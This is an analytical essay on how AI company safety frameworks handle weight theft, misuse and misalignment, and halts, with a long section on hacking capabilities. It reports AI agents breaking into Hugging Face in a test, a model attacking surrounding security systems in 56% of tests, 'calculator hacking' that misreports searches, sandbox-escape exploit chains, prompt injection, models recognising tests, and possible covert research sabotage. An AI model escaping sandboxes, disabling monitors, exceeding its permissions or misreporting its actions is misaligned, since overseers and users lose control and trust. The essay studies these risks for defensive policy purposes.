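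Anthropic does not claim to be highly protected against the attackers it excludes, but it still has some defences against them. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though in 2025 it called these limits preliminary. They can help protect a model because its weights are so large. In a hypothetical case, a thief who could send out one megabyte per second without attracting attention would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model.

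Anthropic justified the exclusion with two premises, one about weapons and one about AI research. The weapons premise was that Anthropic's scenario requires many users, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to lead to that many.

Jailbreaks are probably more common than thefts, but a single theft can also give many people access to the model if the thief puts the weights online. Anthropic writes in its own report that theft would allow "persistent and unfettered access". Its weapons scenario requires that kind of access because building such a weapon involves long projects and repeated questions. Jailbreaks often make a model less capable, and Anthropic aims to fix them within days or weeks, whereas nobody can recall weights that have been published.

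Suppose a jailbreak works for two weeks before Anthropic fixes it, while a leaked model remains the most capable one available without safeguards for thirty weeks. If the same number of people use each, one leak does as much damage as fifteen jailbreaks. Theft would then be the smaller danger only if it were less than a fifteenth as likely as a jailbreak. It may well be that unlikely, but Anthropic's changelog includes no estimate.

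The premise is more plausible for some of the excluded insiders than for others. An intelligence service that steals a model would probably keep it secret, and a state that wants an ordinary biological weapon can hire experts, so leaving state agents out of the standard is defensible at this threshold. But an employee who has a grievance, or who believes that all AI should be open, might publish the weights at once. The standard doesn't cover him either if he can request access to them.

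Anthropic's reasoning also doesn't apply to its higher weapons threshold, for models that can replace scarce experts. One well-funded team with such a model would be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the number of users matters much less. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 to the industry at this threshold, but it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 itself, which doesn't oblige Anthropic to cover the insiders it left out.

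Anthropic's second premise was that the threats at its lower threshold for AI research "generally" don't depend on theft. A model reached that threshold, which Anthropic has since dropped, if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had in mind sabotage by AI systems, which is a real danger and doesn't require theft. But a thief could also use the model to speed up their own research, which is why Google recommends SL3. Anthropic now takes much the same view of its single, higher research threshold. It recommends that developers at that threshold show that even top-tier states couldn't cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

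There is a better argument for the second premise, which Anthropic didn't make. A rival that wants to speed up its research may be more interested in methods than in weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal such methods, some as simple as a short conversation or a glance at a screen. If insiders can memorize the methods, keeping them from copying the weights removes only part of the danger, so weight security is less valuable against a rival laboratory, though not against someone who wants to use the finished model.

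### How long a thief stays ahead

A stolen model loses much of its special value once anyone can download an equally good one. The period before that runs from the theft to the release, and then from the release to the first open equivalent. If a thief takes the weights three months before release and an open equivalent appears four months after release, the thief has seven months of exclusive, unguarded use.

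The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months, on average, since January. It measures the lag on an index that combines many tests. An earlier estimate was three months.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model.

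| Estimate | Lag of open models | Thief's exclusive use, if he steals the weights three months before release |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | 7 months |
| AISI, cyber | 4 to 7 months | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | 6 to 7 months | 9 to 10 months |

These estimates are rough. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's general estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months and the thief would have nearly eleven months. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers may run open models through outside providers that degrade them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag at four to eight months.

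Averages may also mislead about the models most worth stealing, because a thief who takes a model just after a jump in ability could stay ahead of open models for longer than the averages suggest. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American test, the newer open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

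"Exclusive" also needs some qualification. Rival companies may have similar closed models, and from the release date the public can use the stolen model with safeguards. Defenders can then start to catch up, so the first three months are probably the most dangerous. After that, the thief has an advantage only in uses that the developer's safeguards would block, but those are the uses that matter for misuse risk.

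### What each halt does about theft

A deployment halt does not recover stolen weights. Suppose the developer discovers a danger and postpones release by six months, without knowing about the theft. If open developers reach the same ability on their own schedule, the thief still has seven months before an open equivalent appears, but nobody else outside the company can use even the guarded version in that time. If open developers rely partly on training on the outputs of released models (distillation), the delay may hold them back too. The thief could then have thirteen months: three before the planned release, six of delay, and four until an open equivalent.

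A deployment halt meant to prevent misuse works poorly if the weights have already been stolen, but it can make theft harder if they haven't. Commercial models generally have to be available online at all times, and RAND points out that this limits how far a company can isolate them. A company that isn't selling a model can keep fewer copies and disconnect them from the outside world. The halt makes theft harder only if the company takes these steps, which is difficult while its researchers use the model every day.

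A development halt prevents the company from creating more capable weights that could be stolen, but it doesn't protect the model already on the company's servers. To protect that model, the company would have to withdraw access from most of its staff, store the weights offline or delete them. Any of these would restrict or end internal use, so a halt to internal deployment best protects existing weights. The category-based rule doesn't call for that halt when the danger is misuse.

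Defenders of the usual rule could reply that security teams should handle theft and that halts are the wrong tool. If the weights are secure enough, premise 2 is close to true. This reply is good where security is strong enough to stop the likely thieves. It is weakest for hacking, where states are plausible thieves and the recommended security level is only "2+", and stronger for basic weapons, where states gain little from the model.

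Accepting the reply also means conceding that premise 2 holds only if a developer can secure its next model against the people likely to steal it. If it cannot, misuse risk alone is a reason not to train the model, because the model could be stolen even if it were never released. Google's framework already allows for this, since it makes adequate security a condition for further development even at its misuse thresholds.

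### Stolen models that are misaligned

A stolen model can itself be dangerous, even if the thief means no harm. A company may be keeping a model back because it doesn't trust the model. For example, it may have seen the model deceive its testers and decided to run it only under close monitoring and without internet access. A thief gets the model without the monitoring. He may not know about the test results, and he will probably give the model tools and a network connection because he stole it to do useful work.

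Google warns at its research thresholds that thieves could deploy highly capable models "without adequate control and oversight". The resulting harm wouldn't fit the category of misuse or misalignment, because a person committed the theft that made it possible, but the model might then pursue aims that neither the developer nor the thief intended. If a developer halts release because of misuse and controls internal use because of misalignment, neither measure reduces the harm once a thief runs the model on his own machines.

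Some security measures work whether a person or the model itself is trying to take the weights. A limit on outgoing data slows down a model copying itself to another computer just as it slows down a spy. A rule that two people must approve access, one with a physical key, should be even harder for a model to satisfy than for an employee. Google accepts that RAND did not design its security levels for the research thresholds, but uses them as the best reference available.

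Anthropic now counts AI systems among its insiders, which could affect who falls under the insider exclusion in the ASL-3 security standard. If the 2025 definition also applied to AI systems, a model that helps run the systems that process its own weights would have the access of a sophisticated insider, and would belong to the group that the standard left out.

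## How wide release raises the risk from a misaligned model

A thief who copies a misaligned model can run it without monitoring and connect it to whatever he likes. Customers also connect models to whatever they like, with the developer's permission. If premise 3 of the usual argument is right, release still adds little to the danger of a misaligned model.

OpenAI's November 2026 account of how it manages risk titles the part on external deployment "protect against misuse and misalignment at scale". The part on internal deployment also covers alignment, so OpenAI seems to think that the danger from a misaligned model starts during internal use and grows on release.

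### What release adds

Wide release raises the risk most obviously by increasing the number of running copies. A company's staff might give a model a million tasks a day, while the public might give it a billion, and each task is another chance for something to go wrong. The copies have the same weights and therefore the same flaws, so a news event or software update that triggers bad behaviour in one could trigger it in thousands at once. Copies can also work together, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, though that happened during a test.

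The public also puts a model in more varied situations than an AI company's staff do. Staff probably ask mostly for code and help with research, so a flaw that appears only in, say, conversations about family disputes might never show up in their use. Even small changes of wording can matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) took 309 harmful requests and had an AI model reword each one 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. When Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer was less than one in a million, but one rewording raised it to 19%. A malicious user might make these requests, so the experiment is closer to misuse than to misalignment, but models are presumably sensitive to wording in innocent requests as well.

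A model can do more once customers connect it to their own systems. OpenAI's employees can already let internal models use the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November document. A customer might add a bank's payment system or a hospital's patient records, and the developer may never find out.

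Finally, people come to depend on a released model. This makes the model harder to withdraw, so a flawed one may stay in use for longer, though dependence doesn't make a harmful act more likely. OpenAI has had this problem on a small scale. Transformer reports that the company took down an internal model because of safety concerns, and that an employee described how this hurt OpenAI's own progress. The company later restored the model for internal use with better safeguards. Withdrawing a model from millions of customers would be harder, especially if some of them had dismissed the people who used to do the work.

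### One failure in ten million

Suppose that once in every 10 million tasks, a model does something seriously harmful that nobody asked for. Staff give it 1 million tasks a day, and after release the public gives it 1 billion.

| All figures invented | Internal use | External use |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Harmful acts per day | 0.1 | 100 |
| Daily damage if every act does 1 unit | 0.1 | 100 |
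| Daily damage if an internal act does 1,000 units | 100 | 100 |
| Daily damage if an internal act does 10,000 units | 1,000 | 100 |

If a model does harm about once every ten days when used inside the company, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that two weeks of internal use will pass without an incident. The company might then release the model believing it is safe, and face a hundred incidents on the first day because the model is used so much more.

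External use has 1,000 times as many tasks as internal use, so internal use is the larger risk only if an internal act does more than 1,000 times as much damage as an external one. This is unlikely for ordinary accidents, since a deleted database is about as bad for a customer as for the developer. It is much more plausible if the internal act changes how the developer trains its next model.

The failure rate may differ between the company and its customers. Internal models are often newer and less guarded, which would raise the rate inside the company, but staff use is less varied, which would lower it. Adding up damage is also questionable when the concern is catastrophe. Losing a hundred databases a day would be a scandal, but it wouldn't amount to the kind of harm that safety frameworks address. That kind of harm would require at least one customer to have given the model access to something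 that could cause a catastrophe.

The calculation also treats harmful acts as random accidents. A model with a stable hidden aim could behave well on a billion ordinary tasks and act on that aim only when it had a good opportunity. The risk would then depend less on the number of copies and more on what they could access. Release would still increase the risk by giving the model more opportunities to choose from.

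### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A typical safety test has only hundreds or thousands of queries, so developers usually can't measure a failure rate of one in 10 million before release and decide whether to accept it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict from a test of this size what would happen in a much larger deployment.

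The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, made use of the fact that a model's answers vary. A model might refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. They call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Even if nothing goes wrong in a test, these probabilities indicate how close the model came. The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, *p*, of each query in the test.
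2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the most dangerous one in 100,000.

A small test can mislead. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a 1-in-100-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros falls from eight to four, and on the fitted line it keeps halving each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then have a 1-in-100 chance, and the most dangerous in 100,000 a 1-in-10 chance. Yet a test that sent 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly not produce the behaviour.

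Jones and colleagues first tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

To test misaligned choices, they then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave it multiple-choice questions under those prompts. The misaligned answer to each question would gain the model power, keep it from being shut down, or move its weights or other important information elsewhere. The researchers estimated how many prompts would make the model prefer that answer, using only samples in which no prompt had done so. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11. A simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, was typically wrong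 by a factor of more than 10,000.

An error of that size is tolerable for some purposes. In the invented example, a forecast of 100 harmful acts a day could mean anything from 9 to 1,100, and even 9 would be reason enough not to release the model. But answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what a model does with real tools. Jones and colleagues also drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same source, so they tested the effect of more queries but not of different ones. Their method can therefore help account for the extra copies that release brings, but not for new situations or affordances.

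Estimating the probabilities in the first step can take a lot of computation, because it means asking a model the same thing thousands of times. To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. If the altered version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, they counted that answer as a thousandth of one. This gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

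Their results also show that checking a single answer to each request can miss harmful answers that appear over many attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer by default to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. The experiments used small models that don't reason at length before answering, and the method needs access to the weights, so outsiders can't use it on most leading models.

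*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour without access to the model's weights. The method splits the behaviour into stages and multiplies their probabilities. If one prompt in ten gives a long answer, and one in ten of those answers is much longer, the probability of a much longer answer is 1 in 100. The researchers tried the method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, but for those two models they measured only excessively long answers. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

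OpenAI has tried a more direct approach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut conversations off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared these forecasts with the model's behaviour in real use. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had started using the method in its safety reviews (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*).

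The simulation also made some large errors. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Overall, it was not clearly more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

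These faults are common compared with the one in the invented example. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is just under 10%. They also caution that their results may not hold if a new model has very different affordances.

The same team used roughly 120,000 employee coding sessions to simulate work inside OpenAI. A second AI model imitated the tools' responses, so the model under test could take harmful actions without affecting live systems. Another model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Simulation can therefore help with decisions about internal deployment as well as release, at least for faults common enough to appear in a sample of this size.

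Predicting misalignment before training would be better still, but that research is at an early stage. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) presents more than 5,000 questions about how further training on a given dataset would change a model, such as whether it would become more deceptive or more inclined to flatter. Leading AI models did poorly when simply asked for forecasts. For now, a developer may have to decide on a release without knowing whether its model fails once in 10 million tasks or once in a billion. At a billion tasks a day, the first rate would mean about a hundred harmful acts a day, and the second about one.

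### Sabotage inside AI companies

Premise 3 is most persuasive for the AI companies themselves, because their internal models often have the most sensitive access. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings requires heavy reliance on the system, sensitive access, and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and to deceive. Together, these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raised the odds of a later global catastrophe, if someone directed it towards that goal deliberately or by accident.

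Anthropic expects near-term misalignment risk to come mainly from systems that major AI companies use extensively. Such a system could manipulate how the company trains and deploys its successors, and the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe.

Transformer suggests that a model could sabotage research in undramatic ways, such as altering a few numbers, burying inconvenient results or steering researchers towards dead ends. It adds that this would be very hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Models also have more and more chances to do this. OpenAI says the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months, and Anthropic says Claude writes over 80% of the company's code.

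An internal act of this kind could well do more than 1,000 times the damage of an external one. If a model gave its successor a hidden flaw, every copy of the successor would have it, and the successor might pass it on. Google's rules on high-risk internal deployment reflect a similar worry. If the main danger is a model that corrupts its successors, halting release leaves most of the danger in place.

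Anthropic's policy doesn't support the rest of premise 3, though. It lists government among the high-stakes settings where the same kind of sabotage could later occur, and a government can use a model only if the developer makes it available outside the company. Wide release also tends to create two of the threshold's conditions, heavy reliance and sensitive access. And the flaw in the successor would do much of its damage only after the company released it. Part of the huge multiplier on internal sabotage therefore comes from release.

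For internal work that meets the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can rest mostly on what the systems are unable to do. As they become more capable, it will probably need a combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic plans to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices, and the overall risk in its published risk reports. It expects to keep meeting the recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

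### Hosted models and published weights

The risk added by release also depends on whether the developer can undo it. Most leading models are hosted, meaning customers send requests to a service that the developer or its partners run. The developer can therefore cut off access, change the model or restrict what it may do. The total number of harmful acts is the daily number multiplied by the days before withdrawal. At 100 a day, a fault that takes ten days to find and four more to debate leads to 1,400 harmful acts.

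Switching the model off should be quick. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that can stop its research models from producing output within 35 seconds. If a public service took as long to stop, a model that handles a billion tasks a day would start only about 400,000 more, and those would probably not include another harmful act. Most of the delay would come from noticing the fault and deciding to act on it, and the decision is harder if hospitals or banks depend on the model.

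Nobody can switch off published weights. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to adopt it, but anyone can keep using the old one. If a quarter of the use in the example stayed on the flawed version, that version would cause 25 harmful acts a day for as long as that use continued. The developer would also be unable to see what the model was doing, so it might never learn of most of these acts.

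Publishing a model lets outsiders look for faults with methods like the one Angell and colleagues developed, without needing the developer's permission. This is a real benefit, but if they find a dangerous fault, the flawed model is already on other people's computers.

Google exempts weights from its security requirements if it judges them worth publishing, even when the model is at its misalignment threshold. The company should need better evidence to publish a model's weights than to offer the same model as a service, because it can never reverse publication.

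### Starting with a small release

Defenders of early release can reply that limited use outside the company reduces misalignment risk by exposing faults while the stakes are low. This argument has considerable merit. A developer needs about 30 million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks. Internal use would take 30 days to produce that many, a release to 1% of the public would take three days, and a full release would take about 43 minutes.

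The model would do harm three times on average during those 30 million tasks, whoever was using it. If the company then needs a week to notice the fault and withdraw the model, the small release leads to about seven more harmful acts and the full release to 700. With a small release, the company finds the fault much sooner than with internal use, and with far less harm than in a full release.

Google may skip its full assessment of dangerous capabilities for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body within the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. This applies even to a model that has reached a threshold.

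A model in a small release would also have fewer clues that it was being tested than it would in a formal test, so it would have less reason to behave unusually well. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from evaluations, it recognised at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests, but labelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests.

But a small release helps much less against the kind of sabotage Anthropic worries about, which would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. It is also a weak test for a hidden aim. Trusted testers are unlikely to connect the model to a power grid, for example, so it might behave well only because it has nothing worth sabotaging.

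The reply also contradicts premise 3. The stakes are low in a small release because the model has few copies, can reach few systems and has few people depending on it. If wide release added little to the danger, developers would have no reason to start small.

A deployment halt therefore reduces misalignment risk as well as misuse risk, but the size of the reduction depends on how much harm the model can do through the company's own internal use, which the halt doesn't stop. In the invented example, the halt removes 99.9% of the daily damage if internal and external acts are equally harmful, half if internal acts are 1,000 times as harmful, and only about 9% if they are 10,000 times as harmful.

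Even these reductions depend on internal use staying the same. A company that withdraws a popular model frees a lot of computing power that its researchers would be glad to use. If just 1% of the lost external tasks became internal ones, the model would do 11 million internal tasks a day instead of 1 million. If internal acts were 1,000 times as bad as external ones, the total daily damage would rise from 200 units to 1,100. To be sure of reducing the risk, the company would have to limit internal use too.

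## Cyber capabilities that serve both human attackers and the model itself

Under premise 4 of the usual argument, each dangerous capability belongs to one kind of risk, so a developer knows in advance which halt a test result should trigger. Hacking is hard to assign to one kind because a criminal can use a model's hacking skill to break into a bank, and the model can use the same skill to get around limits its developer has set.

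### How one skill serves both

Hackers usually get into a computer through flaws in its software. A flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about is called a zero-day, and a working method of using a flaw is called an exploit. Browsers and operating systems confine risky code to a sandbox, a closed-off area with few permissions, so an attacker may need one exploit to run code inside the sandbox, another to get out, and a third to take full control of the machine.

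In 2026, experts tested the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to complete control.

A criminal could use the first chain against anyone who opened the wrong file in a browser. The second is closer to what a model would need to exceed its own permissions. AI companies run models in sandboxes too, with limited permissions and monitoring software. A model that can turn limited permissions into complete control might be able to leave the sandbox and switch off the monitoring. It could do this without a hidden plan, if breaking out were the quickest way to finish a task.

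In a later AISI test, a model took a route that its testers hadn't intended. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in, and asked models to take control of its research area. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But AISI had misconfigured a router, which let a model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Nothing suggests that this broke the rules of the test, but the same readiness to use any opening could be dangerous in a test with boundaries that mattered.

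The result has other limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. The test is also better evidence of how well the models can hack on their own than of how much they could help a human attacker, which it didn't measure.

Biology is easier to assign to misuse, at least for now, because a misaligned model can do little with a pathogen recipe without a laboratory. Even there, premise 4 may not last. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology by completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention, once someone has connected it to the right equipment. A hacking model already has most of the equipment it needs, because it runs on a computer.

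Hacking skill can also weaken the protections against every other danger. OpenAI warns that a model that can both bypass sandboxing or monitoring and work for long periods without direction could compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks".

### Safeguards against people and against models

OpenAI uses different arguments to show that malicious users and misaligned models won't cause severe harm. For malicious users, it can argue that the model refuses harmful requests, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model can't act on its own, that its values or obedience rule out harm, that oversight will stop it, or that it has no access to anything it could use to do harm.

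Some of these safeguards work against both, but most do much more against one than the other:

| Safeguard | Against a criminal customer | Against a model exceeding its permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Blocks many attacks | Little help if nobody has made a harmful request |
| Checking who the users are | Keeps many criminals out | No help if the user is honest |
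| Banning accounts | Stops a known offender, at least for a while | Leaves the model running for everyone else |
| Restricting tools and network access | Some help, but honest customers lose the tools too | Limits what the model can reach |
| Evidence that the model follows instructions | Little help, since the criminal may be giving them | Strong, if the evidence is good |

The last row contains a conflict, because a perfectly obedient model would never exceed its permissions but would also be an ideal tool for a criminal. Developers therefore have to train a model to stay within its permissions and also refuse to obey some of its users.

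The two kinds of safeguard also differ in whom they trust. Refusal training relies on the model to stop a bad user, while Astra's misalignment monitor sometimes relies on the user's judgment. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. That is sensible if the user is honest and the model has gone wrong, but a criminal would approve the action.

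Vetting customers reduces the risk of misuse but makes misalignment matter more. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, in November 2026 and at first offered it only to a small number of approved customers because it could supercharge cyberattacks. Approved customers are unlikely to be criminals, but their model is better at hacking than those available to the public, so it could do more harm if it went beyond its assigned task. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* emphasises that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

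Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time in a test that gave it chances to go outside them, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That would be about 7 breaches in 10,000 attempts instead of 551. Whether this large improvement is good enough depends on what the model can reach when it breaks out.

Prompt injection is even harder to classify as misuse or misalignment. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads them while working for someone else may follow them. The attacker has no account to ban, the user has done nothing wrong, and the model may have no aims of its own. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

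### Where the frameworks put cyber

Google lists cyber under misuse. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google describes models as "assisting" in an attack, which implies that a person is carrying it out. Google therefore requires the deployment mitigations for this threshold only for external deployment.

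Google's misalignment threshold may cover some of what this leaves out. The ability to evade basic oversight counts towards that threshold, and a model skilled at hacking presumably has that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses the danger from high-risk internal use and, if it finds the risk unacceptable, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. But a model could reach the cyber threshold but not the misalignment threshold, and Google would then not require any deployment mitigations when its staff used the model, even for high-risk work.

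OpenAI treats cyber as a tracked category of its own, with two thresholds:

- A model is at High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations.
- A model is at Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems in real use, and write exploits that work against them. It is also at Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

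At High, the model automates work that criminals already do, so misuse is the more obvious risk. At Critical, a person only has to supply the goal. The definition of Critical includes the model acting on its own, so OpenAI can no longer argue that the model is safe because it can't. A model at this level could do as much damage pursuing a mistaken goal as pursuing one that a criminal gave it.

None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is specific to cyber capabilities. Hacking skill can still matter to the threshold for misaligned systems, but it fits poorly there because that threshold applies to systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, and a model that is good at hacking may gain access that nobody gave it. Anthropic can restrict hacking by other means, but under these thresholds a model's score on a hacking test would not by itself trigger any safeguards.

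Only OpenAI therefore ties cyber explicitly to both kinds of risk. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who posts as ailabwatch, read cyber as the only category that triggers OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment. His reading is correct for the guidelines on models at High capability.

He also thought the reading might be too broad or too narrow. The safeguards might apply only if a model at High in cyber also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Or long-range autonomy might be enough to trigger them for a model at High in any category, including biology. OpenAI's text gives some support to both interpretations.

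The reading fails at the Critical level, because OpenAI wants its approach there to withstand misalignment in every category. It also doesn't match OpenAI's practice by August 2026, when OpenAI required monitoring for unauthorised actions in all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That rule depends on the model's overall capability and access to tools, regardless of its cyber score.

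Stein-Perlman also thought the Critical threshold for cyber sounded "extremely high". Less than 17 months after publishing the definition, OpenAI announced that a model had met it.

### The two halts on Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the weights. It also extended monitoring to all agentic use of Astra, including during training and evaluation.

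Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Eleven days later, a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold while OpenAI moved them to safer environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

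On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but the company worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two zero-days. In an outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges against real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra.

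OpenAI said a model this capable could cause severe harm if a malicious person used it or if the model took unauthorised actions. It noted that the second risk applies to both internal development and external deployment. The additional safety work was meant to address both risks, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

OpenAI released Astra in early September but kept its advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. The ordinary version was better protected against misuse than earlier models. In tests that tried to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other filters might have caught some of the requests it did not refuse.

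One finding about capability had led OpenAI to partly halt both development and deployment. If OpenAI had seen cyber purely as a misuse risk and accepted premises 1 and 2, it would have held back the release and let internal work continue. Concern about misalignment alone would have given it little reason to reserve the advanced functions for vetted people.

The internal pause is only partly evidence of concern about the model itself, because some of the new requirements, such as encrypting the weights, also protect against theft. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and nobody outside the company can know how strict it would have been with Astra without that break-in.

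OpenAI's response was also milder than its framework suggests. The guideline for Critical is to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards, yet some work on Astra continued. OpenAI could reply that it had specified its requirements by August 7 and needed to stop only the work that fell short of them. That reading is defensible, and a selective pause lets a company continue the safety research it needs. But the August announcement listed types of controls without giving a standard that outsiders could check, so OpenAI alone decided which work could continue.

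Holding back a hacking model hurts defenders, who could use it to find flaws before criminals do. Business Today reported that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has started to release fixes. Giving selected defenders access keeps some of this benefit, and is possible only because the deployment halt was partial.

### Alignment evidence for a better hacker

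OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Part of its evidence came from a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The company gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action, though it had the chance.

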